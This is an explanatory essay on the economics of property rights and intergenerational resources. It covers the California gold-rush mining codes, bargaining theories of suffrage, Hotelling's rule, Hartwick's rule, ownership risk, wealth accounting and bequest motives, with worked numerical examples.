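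Most market models leave this step out. In the auction of ten loaves, the rich bidder wins because everyone assumes the starving man won't grab one. Bouckaert (1999), in *Original Assignment of Private Property*, compares letting the first comer keep unowned things with auctioning them. He openly assumes that a society has already settled who holds political power. He also notes that a government has to take control of land before it can auction it, sometimes by conquest. He adds that the American West had no owners under United States law, though Native Americans' own systems might have recognised some.

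### Property with and without a state

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that there is no property without a common authority that people fear. Where there is none, he thought, each person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. Jeremy Bentham, writing around 1800, described property as an expectation of continuing to benefit from a thing, and thought only law could make that expectation secure.

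Others deny that property needs a state. Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, traces this tradition to Samuel Pufendorf and David Hume, who saw property as a convention that people settle into because it spares them constant fights. He points out that people traded over long distances well before large states existed, which suggests that they already recognised one another's possessions.

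*Property, Power, and Freedom* explains that libertarians and others in the natural-rights tradition believe people have a moral duty to respect property whether or not a state forces them to. Even if they are right, an owner whose neighbours ignore that duty still can't sell her land. The claim about power concerns what she can do with her property, not whether she deserves to keep it.

### Sutter's gold

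In January 1848 a carpenter building a sawmill for the Californian rancher John Sutter found gold. Sutter asked the military governor for title to the land, but the governor refused. Sutter then relied on an agreement with local Indians, whom he had promised $200 worth of goods a year, and asked miners for up to half of what they dug. They paid something at first, but he lowered his demand to a third and gave up that summer when a party from Oregon refused to pay.

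In *The California Gold Rush*, Umbeck (1977) studied what people do about ownership when no government assigns it. By his definition, an owner must first be able to exclude others, because nobody can sell what anyone may take. California came close to the conditions he needed. In February 1848 the governor abolished the Mexican rules on mining land without replacing them. Until 1866 the miners were trespassing on federal land, but the government left them alone. In the early years it could hardly have removed them, because soldiers earning $7 a month were deserting to look for gold.

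At first there was so much gold-bearing land that a miner who felt crowded could move upstream. Then almost 40,000 people landed at San Francisco in 1849. Miners began holding meetings where they elected a chairman and voted on rules for the district. Each man received a claim, a marked plot that only he could work. He usually lost it if he left it idle for more than a few days, but while he kept to the rules, the other miners would help him drive off intruders. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these sets of rules, and in every case the miners had decided by majority vote.

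### Dividing the ground

In later work, published in 1981, Umbeck predicted how large the claims would be. A miner could spend his day digging or fighting for more ground, and he would fight only until the extra ground was no longer worth the digging time he gave up for it. If everybody could foresee the result, they could skip the fighting and vote for the same division. Equally good fighters would therefore get equal claims where the gold was evenly spread, and smaller claims where the ground was richer.

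Suppose nine equally strong miners share 120 feet of riverbank. Half of it holds two ounces of gold per foot and the other half holds one, for a total of 180 ounces. If each claim holds 20 ounces, no miner has a reason to fight for a different one. Six miners would have 10 feet each on the rich half, and three would have 20 feet each on the poor half. A miner who could fight as well as two others would get twice as much gold.

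The miners' codes broadly fit this view. Within a district, miners allowed everyone the same maximum claim on the same kind of ground, but claim sizes ranged from about 10 feet square to 100 feet square across districts. In 1856 the miners of Kelsey set claims of 5,000 square feet in newly discovered ravines and 9,000 square feet on ground already worked, which presumably held less gold. They also gave the discoverer of new ground an extra claim, which looks more like a reward than a measure of his strength.

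In one of Umbeck's cases, the first miners to reach a river bar had taken large claims. Latecomers soon outnumbered them, called a meeting and voted to cut claims to forty feet, and the holders could not stop them. Umbeck thought majorities prevailed because the miners were about equally able to shoot one another, so the larger side would have won a fight.

Historians and economists have challenged the explanation and the facts. Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that the miners agreed so readily because they shared ideas about equality, respect for property and reward for work. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, adds that Americans rarely fought one another over claims, and that a man facing guns risks his life as well as his working time. But she doubts that American values explain the rules, because miners in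 Brazil developed similar ones in the 1980s.

The claims were also less secure than Umbeck suggested. Karen Clay and Gavin Wright, in *Order Without Law?*, found that the codes covered the rights of claim-jumpers, who took over other men's plots, as fully as the rights of the holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. The peace of the early camps was not typical of the American West either. Research described by the Aix-Marseille School of Economics found that violence was much more frequent where people discovered minerals before a government had arrived.

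The lack of fighting doesn't refute Umbeck, since a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. But people who believed in equality would also have chosen equal claims, so we can't tell from the sizes of the claims whether he or his critics are right. Cases of unequal strength are more useful, though the evidence from them is mixed. Many codes let a sick miner keep his claim even though he couldn't work or defend it. Yet American miners used force to expel men of other ethnic groups from the diggings, and in 1850 California's legislature charged foreign miners $20 a month for permission to dig.

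### Bargaining for rights

The majority on the river bar changed the rules when the balance of strength changed. James Buchanan made this point about whole societies in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*. He argued that people accept existing rights as long as those rights stay within the range of what they would expect to get by renegotiating. A group can therefore demand more when its bargaining position improves and is at risk when that position weakens.

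Fighting is only one source of bargaining power. English kings who needed money for wars had to summon parliaments that could refuse to grant it. Belgian workers held a general strike in 1893, and parliament quickly gave all adult men the vote, though richer and better educated men got extra votes. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21, including millions of soldiers who could not have voted under the old rules.

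On this view, a group has a voice in markets only if it can withhold what others need from it. Slave owners needed their slaves' work but gave them no rights in return. The encyclopedia entry *Violence, Role in Resource Allocation* describes a school of thought which holds that rulers have often used force to make people do work they would not otherwise have done, particularly where land was plentiful. When workers are scarce, they can demand higher wages if they are free to leave, but scarcity also gives their masters more reason to stop them from leaving.

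The best-known version of the bargaining account concerns revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that ruling elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because the elites feared revolution. In their account, payments alone could not have prevented a revolution, because nobody would have believed that the payments would continue.

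In an invented example, poor families live on 10 coins a year under the rule of the rich. A revolution would destroy some of the country's wealth but leave the poor with 12 coins a year from then on. They can organise one in only about one year in ten, perhaps after a lost war. In such a year, the rich can raise their income to 20 with payments. The payments stop once the danger has passed, so the poor would average only 11 coins a year and would do better to revolt. If the rich give them the vote, the poor can set taxes themselves and secure, say, 14 coins every year, so they no longer have a reason to revolt. The rich pay more tax but avoid losing everything in a revolution.

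In the same example, if the poor could threaten revolution every other year, regular payments would give them an average of 15 coins, and the rich could keep power without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that this helps explain why Germany, where the workers' movement was strong, introduced social insurance before it became fully democratic.

British history fits the theory fairly well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. Parliament roughly doubled the electorate in 1867, a year after crowds forced their way into Hyde Park to demand the vote.

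*Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts Acemoglu and Robinson's account with modernization theory, which treats democracy as a product of economic growth. Other scholars stress competition between parties. In 1867, for example, Britain's Conservatives accepted a wider franchise than the Liberals had proposed the year before, partly to outmanoeuvre them. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of the British elite wanted more voters so that politicians would spend money on public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few.

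These explanations overlap, since growth also brought workers together in cities where they could organise, and a party may compete for votes and fear riots at the same time. Women's suffrage is harder for the theory to explain, because New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote in 1893, when nobody expected them to start a revolution. Fear of revolt was probably important in Britain in 1832, but a group can gain political rights even when nobody fears it will revolt.

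A vote does not itself give someone a voice in markets, but voters can use taxes and transfers to increase what poor people have to spend. Acemoglu and Robinson credited the new voters with large redistributive programmes and a fall in inequality, though the wider record is less clear. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) found that democracies collected more tax as a share of national income, but found no robust effect of democracy on inequality.

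### Why the weak keep their houses

A frail woman of ninety can't fight, she no longer works and nobody fears that she will rebel. If property depended only on each owner's own power, she would soon lose her house. Yet in most countries millions of people in her position own homes and savings, and their neighbours leave them alone. The best explanation is that the neighbours own things too. They all benefit from a rule against taking property, and they punish people who break it because they don't want their own property taken next.

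Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same people deal with one another again and again and can respond to what somebody did before. Suppose a stronger neighbour could seize the woman's house and gain G. If he did, other owners would stop respecting his property, and guarding it himself would cost him L a year from the following year on. At an interest rate of r, that stream of losses is worth L / r today. If p is the chance that the others really do respond, he should leave her house alone when

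G < p × L / r.

He would gain 30 coins, but punishment would take 4 coins from him every year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, certain punishment would cost him 80 coins in present value, so he leaves the house alone. He would do the same at any probability of punishment, p, above 37.5 percent, regardless of the woman's own strength.

The other owners also need a reason to respond. Suppose helping her costs a bystander 2 coins, while ignoring the theft raises his own chance of losing 4 coins a year for good by 5 percentage points. The permanent loss is worth 80 coins, so the added risk is worth 0.05 × 80 = 4 coins, and he should help. He also expects to be old one day and will want the rule to protect him then.

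A person may still hope that somebody else will take the trouble to protect a neighbour. Bouckaert notes that close-knit villages manage this problem through gossip and reputation, since a villager who cheats one neighbour has to go on dealing with all the others, but it is harder to manage among strangers. In Kimbrough's computer simulation, agents searched for a resource, could invade one another's plots and could help defend a neighbour's. More successful behaviours spread through the population, and helping neighbours remained rare under all the conditions he tried. A state reduces this problem by taxing everyone to pay for police and courts, though its officials can then decide whom to protect.

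The defence fails when the strong can single out a group without endangering one another's claims. If everyone understands that only members of that group will lose their property, other owners have no reason to feel less safe when a member is robbed. Bystanders then have no selfish reason to help, so p falls towards zero and even a small gain makes theft worthwhile. A visible difference such as language or ancestry makes this easier, because other owners can tell that they are not targets. Old age is a poor basis for singling people out, since the strong expect to become old themselves.

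This would explain why the gold miners treated sick miners and foreign miners so differently. Any American miner might fall ill and need others to respect his claim while he recovered. But he would never become Mexican or Chinese, so he could help drive Mexican and Chinese miners off their claims without making his own less secure.

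## Do resource owners conserve for future generations?

A gold miner who expected others to drive him off his claim had good reason to dig as fast as he could. An owner whose rights are secure can wait, and may leave something in the ground for people born after her. But if she cares only about money, she will wait only when waiting is profitable, which depends on how much later buyers will be able to spend.

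### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how fast a mine's owner would empty it. Livernois explains in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (2009) that Hotelling was replying to conservationists who feared that private markets would use up minerals too quickly.

Suppose a ton of ore sells for 50 coins and costs 20 to dig out, so the owner clears 30. At 5 percent interest, she can sell today and have 31.50 coins in a year's time. If she expects to clear more than that by selling next year, she should leave the ore where it is. If she expects less, she should sell now. When many owners decide to sell now, today's price falls and next year's rises, because less ore will be left. When they decide to wait, the opposite happens. The adjustment stops only when they no longer care which year they sell in:

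p₁ − c = (1 + r) × (p₀ − c),

where p₀ and p₁ are the prices this year and next, c is the cost of extraction and r is the interest rate. This is Hotelling's rule. Economists call the gap between the price and the cost of extracting one more ton the scarcity rent, and the rule requires it to rise at the rate of interest. Here it grows by 5 percent, from 30 to 31.50 coins, but the price grows by only 3 percent, from 50 to 51.50.

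The rent rises more slowly if each ton dug makes the next one harder to reach. The mine then closes when the remaining ore costs more to extract than anyone will pay for it, and that ore stays in the ground for good.

### A hundred tons for two generations

To see how the rule divides a resource over time, imagine two generations with 100 tons of a mineral that costs nothing to extract. In each generation, buyers take q tons when the price is p = 120 − q. Money invested by the first generation doubles by the time of the second, as it would in thirty years at about 2.3 percent. Owners are then indifferent between the two periods only if the second price is twice the first:

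120 − q₂ = 2 × (120 − q₁), where q₁ + q₂ = 100.

The solution is that the first generation uses 73.3 tons and the second 26.7. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different divisions:

| Assumption | First generation uses | Second generation uses | First price | Second price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally rich generations, money doubles | 73.3 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 93.3 |
| Money does not grow | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
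| Second generation will pay half as much | 92 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| One monopolist owns everything | 53.3 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

When the two generations are equally rich, the first gets more than half of the 100 tons only because money earns interest. If money grew sixfold between the generations, the first would use all 100.

In the third row, the second generation has the same needs as before but is poorer, so it will pay only half as much for any given amount. Its share falls from 26.7 tons to 8. With only 8 tons, a generation as rich as the first would pay 112 coins for one more, while the first generation values its last ton at only 28. Even after halving the 112 coins to allow for interest, moving a ton to the later generation would do twice as much good by this measure. No owner will move it, because the people who need it can't pay enough for it.

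A monopolist leaves more for later than competing owners do, because she holds back sales to keep the price up. Hotelling therefore worried that mine owners with few competitors would extract too slowly. In this example the second generation benefits from the monopoly, but the first pays 66.7 coins a ton instead of 46.7.

### Efficient in every year

The philosopher Clark Wolf, who described two farmers who could ruin their land after ninety years of high yields, also gave a more general reason to doubt that efficient markets protect later people. In his example, Eve and Adam each own fields that produce food and woodland that produces fuel. One has too much food and the other too much wood, so they trade every year until no further exchange would help them both, which makes the result Pareto efficient. But this test takes that year's harvest as given and covers only the people trading. If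 the harvest shrinks from 100 baskets to 90 and then to 81, they can still reach an efficient outcome each year. Wolf concluded that an economy could be efficient in every year leading up to a famine.

Applying the test to everybody who will ever live rules out plain waste, such as a way of farming that produces less both now and later, but it still allows decline. To prevent decline, Eve and Adam would have to give up some of their present harvest, which would make them worse off.

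Hotelling's argument does deal with time, but Wolf made two objections. The first, which the two-generation example illustrates, is that prices reflect what later buyers can pay, not what they need. Hotelling expected minerals to run out, yet he assumed buyers would remain rich enough to pay more and more for what was left. Owners who expect poorer buyers might do better if they all held back instead of rushing to sell, but an owner who holds back alone may have to sell later in an even weaker market.

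Wolf's second objection is that real owners don't behave like those in Hotelling's model. A company with heavy debts may need cash immediately, managers may have to show quick profits to keep their jobs, and most people care less about money that arrives after their death.

Resale partly resolves this second objection, since an indebted or elderly owner can sell the mine to somebody more patient. The point about managers is harder to dismiss, since shareholders may not be able to tell whether a mine is being managed well or emptied too fast. The first objection is stronger because it applies even if every owner follows Hotelling's rule.

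### Who starts with the rights

If the second generation gets only 8 tons because it is poor, one remedy is to make it richer. Howarth and Norgaard (1990) wrote in *Intergenerational resource rights, efficiency, and social optimality* that economists had paid little attention to this possibility. They complained that economists often wrote of "optimal depletion" after showing only that depletion was efficient. A stock can be divided efficiently between generations in many ways, just as the baker's auction of ten loaves had more than one efficient outcome. Which division occurs depends on who owns the resource at the start.

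Suppose a trust holds 50 of the 100 tons for the poor second generation. It keeps 26.7 tons and sells the other 23.3 to the first generation at 46.7 coins a ton. The proceeds, about 1,090 coins, double to about 2,180 by the time the second generation can spend them. If this inheritance makes the second generation as willing to pay as the first, the market will allocate 73.3 tons to the first generation and 26.7 to the second, instead of 92 and 8. Prices work the same way in both cases, and both divisions are efficient.

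Norgaard (1991), in *Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity*, reported a fuller model, with labour and machinery as well as a mineral. Two generations overlap across three periods, and the older one can transfer income to the younger. With no transfer, lifetime welfare on the model's scale was 1.73 for the older generation and 0.19 for the younger. A transfer of 1.5 units, about 65 percent of what the younger generation consumed, lowered the older generation's welfare to 1.10 and raised the younger's to 1.13.

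The transfer also raised use of the mineral in the last period from 0.12 units to 0.53, and the price roughly doubled over the three periods instead of nearly tripling. Nobody restricted mining directly. Owners had more reason to save the mineral for the younger generation because it had more to spend.

Howarth and Norgaard (1993), in *Intergenerational transfers and the social discount rate*, found that the market interest rate also depends on how much one generation passes to the next. An analyst who discounts the future at today's market rate therefore accepts today's division of wealth between generations.

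These models also show why fixing ordinary market failures may not be enough. Making a factory pay for its pollution can make the economy more efficient without giving later people a larger share of anything, and Norgaard warned that it could even speed up the use of resources. But the models don't explain how unborn people would acquire their rights, which requires somebody alive today to give up part of the stock and somebody else to hold it for the unborn.

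### Investing the proceeds

The first generation could also use most of the mineral and leave machines, buildings and knowledge in its place. In 1974 the economist Robert Solow found that a society with a fixed stock of a resource could maintain the same level of consumption for ever if capital could replace the resource easily enough. He assumed a constant population and no technical progress.

In a simple version of Solow's model, output is K^0.30 × R^0.05, where K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used each year, and labour is constant. If society halves its use of the resource, it needs only about 12 percent more capital to produce as much as before. It can keep cutting its use so that the stock never runs out, and keep adding capital to make up for the cuts. This works in the model when the exponent on capital is larger than the exponent on the resource.

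John Hartwick showed in 1977 how much such a society has to save. Under his rule, it invests all the scarcity rents from the resource in capital that people can reproduce, and consumes the rest of its output. If an economy uses 50 units of oil in a year at a rent of 10 coins each, it invests 500 coins. At 4 percent interest, the new capital adds 20 coins to the next year's output. The economy also uses one unit less of oil that year, which lowers output by about 10 coins, so output rises by about 10 in total. Under Hotelling's rule, the rent rises to 10.40 coins, so the economy has to invest about 510 coins for the 49 units it uses, which is also about 10 more than before. The extra output covers the extra investment, and consumption stays the same.

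Hartwick's rule requires much more of people than Hotelling's. In the two-generation example, the first generation would have to invest the 3,422 coins that its 73.3 tons are worth. Hotelling's rule governs only the timing of sales, so an owner can follow it and still spend everything she receives on herself.

Both Solow's result and Hartwick's rule depend on capital substituting for the resource. In Solow's model, an ever smaller flow of the resource is enough as long as the capital stock keeps growing. Wolf mocked a similar assumption in his reply to Julian Simon, remarking that no generation could meet its energy needs with a single molecule of fuel. If capital and the resource have to be used together, as boats and fish are in a fishery, a finite stock limits the total amount that an economy without technical progress can ever produce, so consumption must eventually fall however much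 the society invests. Solow's model is more plausible for copper than for a stable climate or a species.

### What mineral prices show

If scarcity rents rise at the rate of interest and other costs stay the same, minerals should become steadily more expensive. Mostly, they have not. Livernois reviewed studies that used prices going back to 1870. The first, published in 1963, found no upward trend up to 1957. In 1982 Margaret Slade thought she saw U-shaped paths in the prices of eleven metals and fuels, with a rise beginning in the 1970s, but later tests cast doubt on this. A 2006 analysis of the same eleven found trends interrupted by sudden jumps. More of these trends fell than rose, and only zinc's price came close to rising steadily.

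The answer also depends on how researchers measure inflation. Two economists who used a lower estimate of past inflation found that copper became more expensive between 1870 and 2000; with the standard estimate, it became cheaper. In *From boom to bust*, Jacks estimates that an index of commodity prices that also includes farm products rose 41 percent in real terms between 1900 and 2023. That is only 0.28 percent a year, far less than investors usually expect to earn.

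Prices can stay flat even when Hotelling's rule holds, because the rent can rise while better machinery reduces the cost of extraction. New discoveries also lower the rent by showing that the resource is less scarce than owners had thought. In 1987 the US Geological Survey put the chance that the world had at least 222 billion barrels of oil left to discover and develop at no more than 5 percent. Over the next two decades the world produced 478 billion barrels and still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. Livernois simulated a price that followed the rule over 100 periods, with falling costs, four unexpected discoveries and small random shocks. Someone who saw only the first 50 or 60 periods would be unlikely to guess that the price followed the rule.

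Measuring the rent itself is a better test, but mining companies rarely publish the figures needed. A study of Canadian nickel found that the rent was at most 5 percent of the metal's value, which is unsurprising because known reserves would have lasted about 70 years. Later work attributed most of the gap between price and cost to the market power of one dominant company. At another mine, monthly records from 1975 to 1981 implied a negative rate of interest, which contradicts the rule.

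The most favourable evidence comes from ancient forests in the US Pacific Northwest. The trees are several hundred years old, so loggers effectively can't replace them. Companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut them, and the winning bid is a good measure of the rent. Livernois and two colleagues found that these bids implied a plausible interest rate of 8.6 percent, but the bids varied so much that the test could easily have missed a failure of the rule. Forests may also suit the theory better because nobody discovers large new stands of ancient trees.

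Livernois concluded that the scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far. The rent could be small because owners rightly expect plenty of ore or new substitutes for a long time, or because they don't look far ahead. Price records don't show which explanation is correct, so they aren't firm evidence that owners have been holding much back for later generations.

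### Wells that owners can't turn down

Under Hotelling's rule, waiting does not change the present value of a barrel, so oil in the ground should be worth today's price less the cost of extraction, whenever the owner plans to sell it. In practice, buyers of whole deposits have often paid only about half that amount.

One reason is that an oil company can't extract its whole reserve whenever it likes. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that output from existing wells in Texas did not respond to the price of oil, but drilling responded strongly. Underground pressure limits how fast a well can produce, and it falls as oil comes out. The paper therefore rewrote Hotelling's problem as a decision about when to drill, and derived a modified version of his rule for the income from a well minus the cost of drilling it.

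This still supports the idea that owners compare present and future profits, although they do so before they drill. It doesn't show that they plan across generations. Testing Wolf's first objection would require deposits of known size whose owners had come to expect poorer buyers. If he is right, these owners should extract faster than owners of similar deposits who expect their buyers to stay rich.

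### Insecure owners

All these calculations assume that an owner will still own the resource when she wants to sell it. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and each year there is a 10 percent chance that a government or an armed group will take her land. She should then discount future income at about 16.7 percent, since 1.05 / 0.90 ≈ 1.167. Timber that will be worth $1,000,000 in twenty years is worth about $377,000 today to a secure owner, but only about $46,000 to her. This gives her a strong reason to cut the trees before someone takes them.

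Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, tested whether owners with insecure claims use resources faster. They built an index of ownership security from countries' forms of government and records of political violence, weighting each factor by how well it explained ordinary investment. They then compared this index with the use of forests and oil.

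For forests, the result was as expected. Across 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, a country whose security index was one standard deviation higher had a change in forest cover that was better by 2.3 percent, about half the average change in the sample. This evidence is fairly weak, because it covers only five years and secure countries differ from insecure ones in many other ways. When Bohn and Deacon controlled for latitude, the estimated effect fell by 40 percent, though it recovered when they excluded rich countries.

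Oil showed the opposite pattern, with a one standard deviation increase in security associated with 46 percent more drilling and 25 percent faster production from known reserves. People can clear a forest with little more than their own labour, but an oil company has to pay for exploration, wells and pipelines before it earns anything. If it fears losing that investment, it may leave the oil in the ground.

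Once the wells exist, insecure ownership may lead to faster extraction, as is usually predicted. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security was low and changed often, production was faster when the risk was higher. Across countries, several kinds of political upheaval were also associated with faster production, although undemocratic government was generally associated with slower production. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, also describe the evidence on insecure ownership as mixed.

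Oil left in the ground in an insecure country is conserved by accident. Norgaard gives a similar example from the United States, where large deposits on public land stayed undeveloped mainly because nobody could agree on how to compensate the people who would suffer the environmental damage. Future people may benefit from such delays, but not because an owner considered what they will want. Since burning oil warms the climate, they might prefer that much of it stay in the ground, and an owner who saves it to sell later gives them no choice about that.

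### Counting what is left

Even owners who time their sales perfectly may spend all the proceeds. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024) adds together each country's machinery and buildings, natural resources, workforce skills and net foreign assets to find out whether it is replacing what it uses up. As Onder and Van Rompaey (2024) explain, the test is whether real wealth per person falls. If it does not, later generations should have at least as many opportunities as the present one.

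This is close to Hartwick's rule, and the World Bank has given similar advice. According to IISD, a research institute, an earlier edition suggested that countries use the rents from fuels and minerals to pay for infrastructure and education, which will produce income after the deposits are gone. The choice matters most in poor countries. In ten of the 24 low-income countries, nature made up more than half of wealth.

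Growth in total wealth can hide the loss of natural resources. Global Reinsurance, a trade publication, reported from the 2021 edition that world wealth grew significantly between 1995 and 2018, while forest wealth per person in low- and middle-income countries fell by 8 percent. Whether roads and schools make up for the lost forests depends on Solow's assumption about substitution. The World Bank acknowledges the problem and has published experimental estimates that allow for limited substitution, but it wants more research before changing the accounts systematically.

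The accounts also have the weakness that Wolf identified in market prices. A country's recorded wealth falls when its fuel reserves are no longer profitable to extract, even though the fuel is still there. The accounts do not distinguish between a fall that happens because cheaper energy has replaced the fuel, in which case later people have lost little, and one that happens because later people have become too poor to buy fuel they may badly need.

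## Do bequests represent future people?

An owner who cares about her children may save for them even when no later buyer would pay her to. In Barro's (1974) model, from *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, a parent cares about her own consumption and her child's welfare, which depends partly on the grandchild's welfare, and so on through later generations. A parent in this model therefore acts on behalf of all her descendants, even if she never thinks beyond her own children.

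### The weight of the eighth generation

Let V₀ be the welfare a parent gets from her own consumption, U₁ her child's total welfare, and β the weight she gives it. Her total welfare is

U₀ = V₀ + βU₁.

The child's welfare has the same form, U₁ = V₁ + βU₂, and so does the grandchild's. Substituting each into the one before gives

U₀ = V₀ + βV₁ + β²V₂ + β³V₃ + …

Economists can treat the whole family as one long-lived agent because a single person who lived forever and discounted her own future would make the same choices.

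The weights shrink quickly. If β is one half, a child counts at 50 percent, a grandchild at 25 percent and the eighth generation at 0.4 percent. With 25 years between generations, this equals discounting welfare at about 2.8 percent a year.

Groth (2016), in *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, estimated the weight from market returns instead. He assumed that savings earn 5 percent a year, incomes grow by 2 percent a year, and an extra dollar does a quarter as much good for someone twice as rich. Under these assumptions, the model matches how much parents actually save only if they give each child about 76 percent of the weight they give themselves, which puts the eighth generation at 11 percent. But the model also implies that interest rates should be higher when productivity grows faster, and Groth cites research that found no such pattern across many countries and more than a century.

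### Undoing the public debt

Barro used the model to argue that government borrowing does not burden later generations. Suppose a parent has 100 coins, her adult child has 20, and she values the child's welfare half as much as her own. If an extra coin does half as much good for someone twice as rich, she will give coins until the child has half as many as she does. She gives 20, leaving her with 80 and the child with 40.

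Now the government cuts her taxes by 10 coins and borrows the money, which the child will have to repay. Ignoring interest, she has 110 coins and the child has 10. She gives the child 30, and they end up with 80 and 40 as before. Economists call this result Ricardian equivalence. It also applies to state pensions, since parents who receive a larger pension at the expense of young workers can leave their children more.

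Families who behave like this protect their heirs from a government that spends at the heirs' expense. They also undo a government's attempts to help those heirs. If the state took 10 coins from the parent and put them in a trust for her child, she would give only 10 coins herself.

This works only if the parent would have given something anyway. If the child earns 60 coins, the child already has more than half of the parent's 100, so the parent gives nothing. The parent might even like to take some of the child's money, but the law doesn't let people leave their debts to their children. Government borrowing has the same effect as leaving a debt. After the tax cut, the parent has 110 coins, and the child is left with 50 after repaying what the government borrowed. Parents who expect their children to be richer than they are may well be in this position.

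In practice, families seem to offset part of the debt. Groth cites a 1987 review that estimated that when the American government borrowed instead of taxing, private saving rose by about half as much as public saving fell.

### Thirteen cents on the dollar

In the example, the parent ends up with 80 coins and the child with 40 however the original 120 are divided, as long as the parent still gives something. *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff 1989; final version published 1992) tested this prediction using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that keeps interviewing children after they leave home, so researchers can match parents with their adult children.

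Researchers compared households within the same extended family and found that a household with 10 percent more income spent about 2.4 percent more on food. If relatives fully shared their resources, a household that earned more than its relatives would not consume more. The distribution of income also affected consumption among rich parents with poor children, even though these parents have the most reason to help under the model.

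Food is a necessity, so spending on it may respond less to income than other spending does. *Consumption and the extended family* (Choi, McGarry and Schoeni, 2016) repeated the test with data from 1999 to 2011 and found the same figure for food. For the broadest measure of spending, available from 2005, the figure was about 4 percent. In a separate calculation, a household's spending was 5 percent higher when its own income was 10 percent higher, but only 0.8 percent higher when its relatives' income was 10 percent higher.

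In 1997 Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff published a more direct test, using survey questions about gifts of money. Among parents who are already giving, moving a dollar from the child's income to the parents' should increase the gift by a dollar. They found that the gift increased by less than 13 cents. If the parent in the example behaved this way, they would give about 21 coins after the tax cut instead of 30, leaving the child with about 31 coins instead of 40.

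Even a parent who loves her child as Barro assumed may not meet the dollar-for-dollar prediction, because she may hold some money back until she knows whether the child's bad year will last. But uncertainty would have to explain a very large gap, and the simpler explanation is that most parents care about their children without treating all the family's money as shared.

### Love, accident and exchange

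Many people inherit nothing. In 1998 only about 30 percent of American households headed by someone over 55 reported ever receiving a transfer of wealth, according to figures by Edward Wolff that Groth cites.

Economists disagree about how much wealth comes from inheritance. In 1981 Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers attributed 70 to 80 percent of private wealth in the United States to transfers between generations, while Franco Modigliani put the share at 20 to 30 percent. They disagreed partly about how to count interest. Someone who inherits 100 coins and leaves them invested at 5 percent has 432 coins thirty years later. Kotlikoff and Summers counted the growth as inherited, while Modigliani counted it as the heir's own saving. In 2017 Facundo Alvaredo, Bertrand Garbinti and Thomas Piketty estimated that inheritance accounted for 50 to 60 percent of private wealth in Europe.

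Large bequests would help future people most reliably if parents adjusted them to what their descendants will need. That depends on why people leave money:

- **Altruism.** A parent who cares about her heirs' welfare, as in Barro's model, leaves more to those who will be poorer. Yet American parents usually divide their estates equally. McGarry (1999) reconciles this with altruism by suggesting that parents use gifts during their lives to help a child who is short of money, and base bequests on the children's long-run prospects.
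- **Accident.** People don't know when they will die, so they keep savings in case they live to be very old, and their heirs get whatever is left. In 1987 Michael Hurd found that retired Americans with children did not spend their savings any more slowly than those without, which suggests that many bequests are accidental.
- **Exchange.** Some parents use an inheritance to influence their children. Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers found in 1985 that children visited and telephoned more often when their parents had more wealth to leave, provided there was a sibling who might inherit instead.
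- **The pleasure of giving.** A parent may enjoy leaving a large sum for its own sake. She then has no reason to leave more if she learns that her heirs will be poor.

The same person can have several of these motives. Groth cites a 1994 estimate by William Gale and John Karl Scholz that intended transfers and bequests account for only about half of net wealth accumulation in the United States. Even intended bequests may reflect exchange or pleasure, and exchange doesn't benefit people born long after the giver has died. A better test of altruism would be whether parents save more after learning that their grandchildren will face hardships.

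### Everybody's in-laws

Barro's model treats each family as a single line of descent, as though each child had only one parent. In *Is Everything Neutral?*, Bernheim and Bagwell (1986) worked out what happens when marriage links these families.

Suppose the Smiths' daughter marries the Joneses' son, and both sets of parents give the couple money. If the government takes $100 from the Smiths and gives it to the Joneses, the Smiths can give the couple $100 less and the Joneses can give them $100 more. Everyone then consumes the same as before, even if the two sets of parents don't care about each other at all.

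The Joneses have another child with other in-laws, so the chain continues. If every couple has two children and all of them marry, each couple is linked to two others through its children and to ten through its grandchildren. Bernheim and Bagwell considered a generation of 25 million couples and treated the links as random. Links through children alone would connect about 87 percent of them, and adding grandchildren would connect more than 99.99 percent. Real people tend to marry neighbours, and some have no children, but a few marriages between groups are enough to join them.

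If gifts flowed along all these links, redistributing money between connected people would have no effect. Even taxes on work and changes in wages would make no difference, because relatives' gifts would cancel them out. What a person owned would hardly matter, and a chain of in-laws would probably have fed the starving man at the bread auction. Bernheim and Bagwell observed that most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than hear that a brother or sister had won it, whereas people in Barro's model wouldn't care which of them won. They concluded that his model does not describe the world even approximately.

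Families can offset public debt only if in-laws cooperate. Suppose a couple receives a $10 tax cut, and the households of its two married children will each owe $10. The couple can cover only half of the $20, so the children's in-laws, who have other married children of their own, must cover the rest. The families can offset the debt only if all of them expect the others to do their part. This weakens a possible defense of Barro, that people respond to their own children's needs but ignore distant in-laws, and so offset public debt without undoing every other policy.

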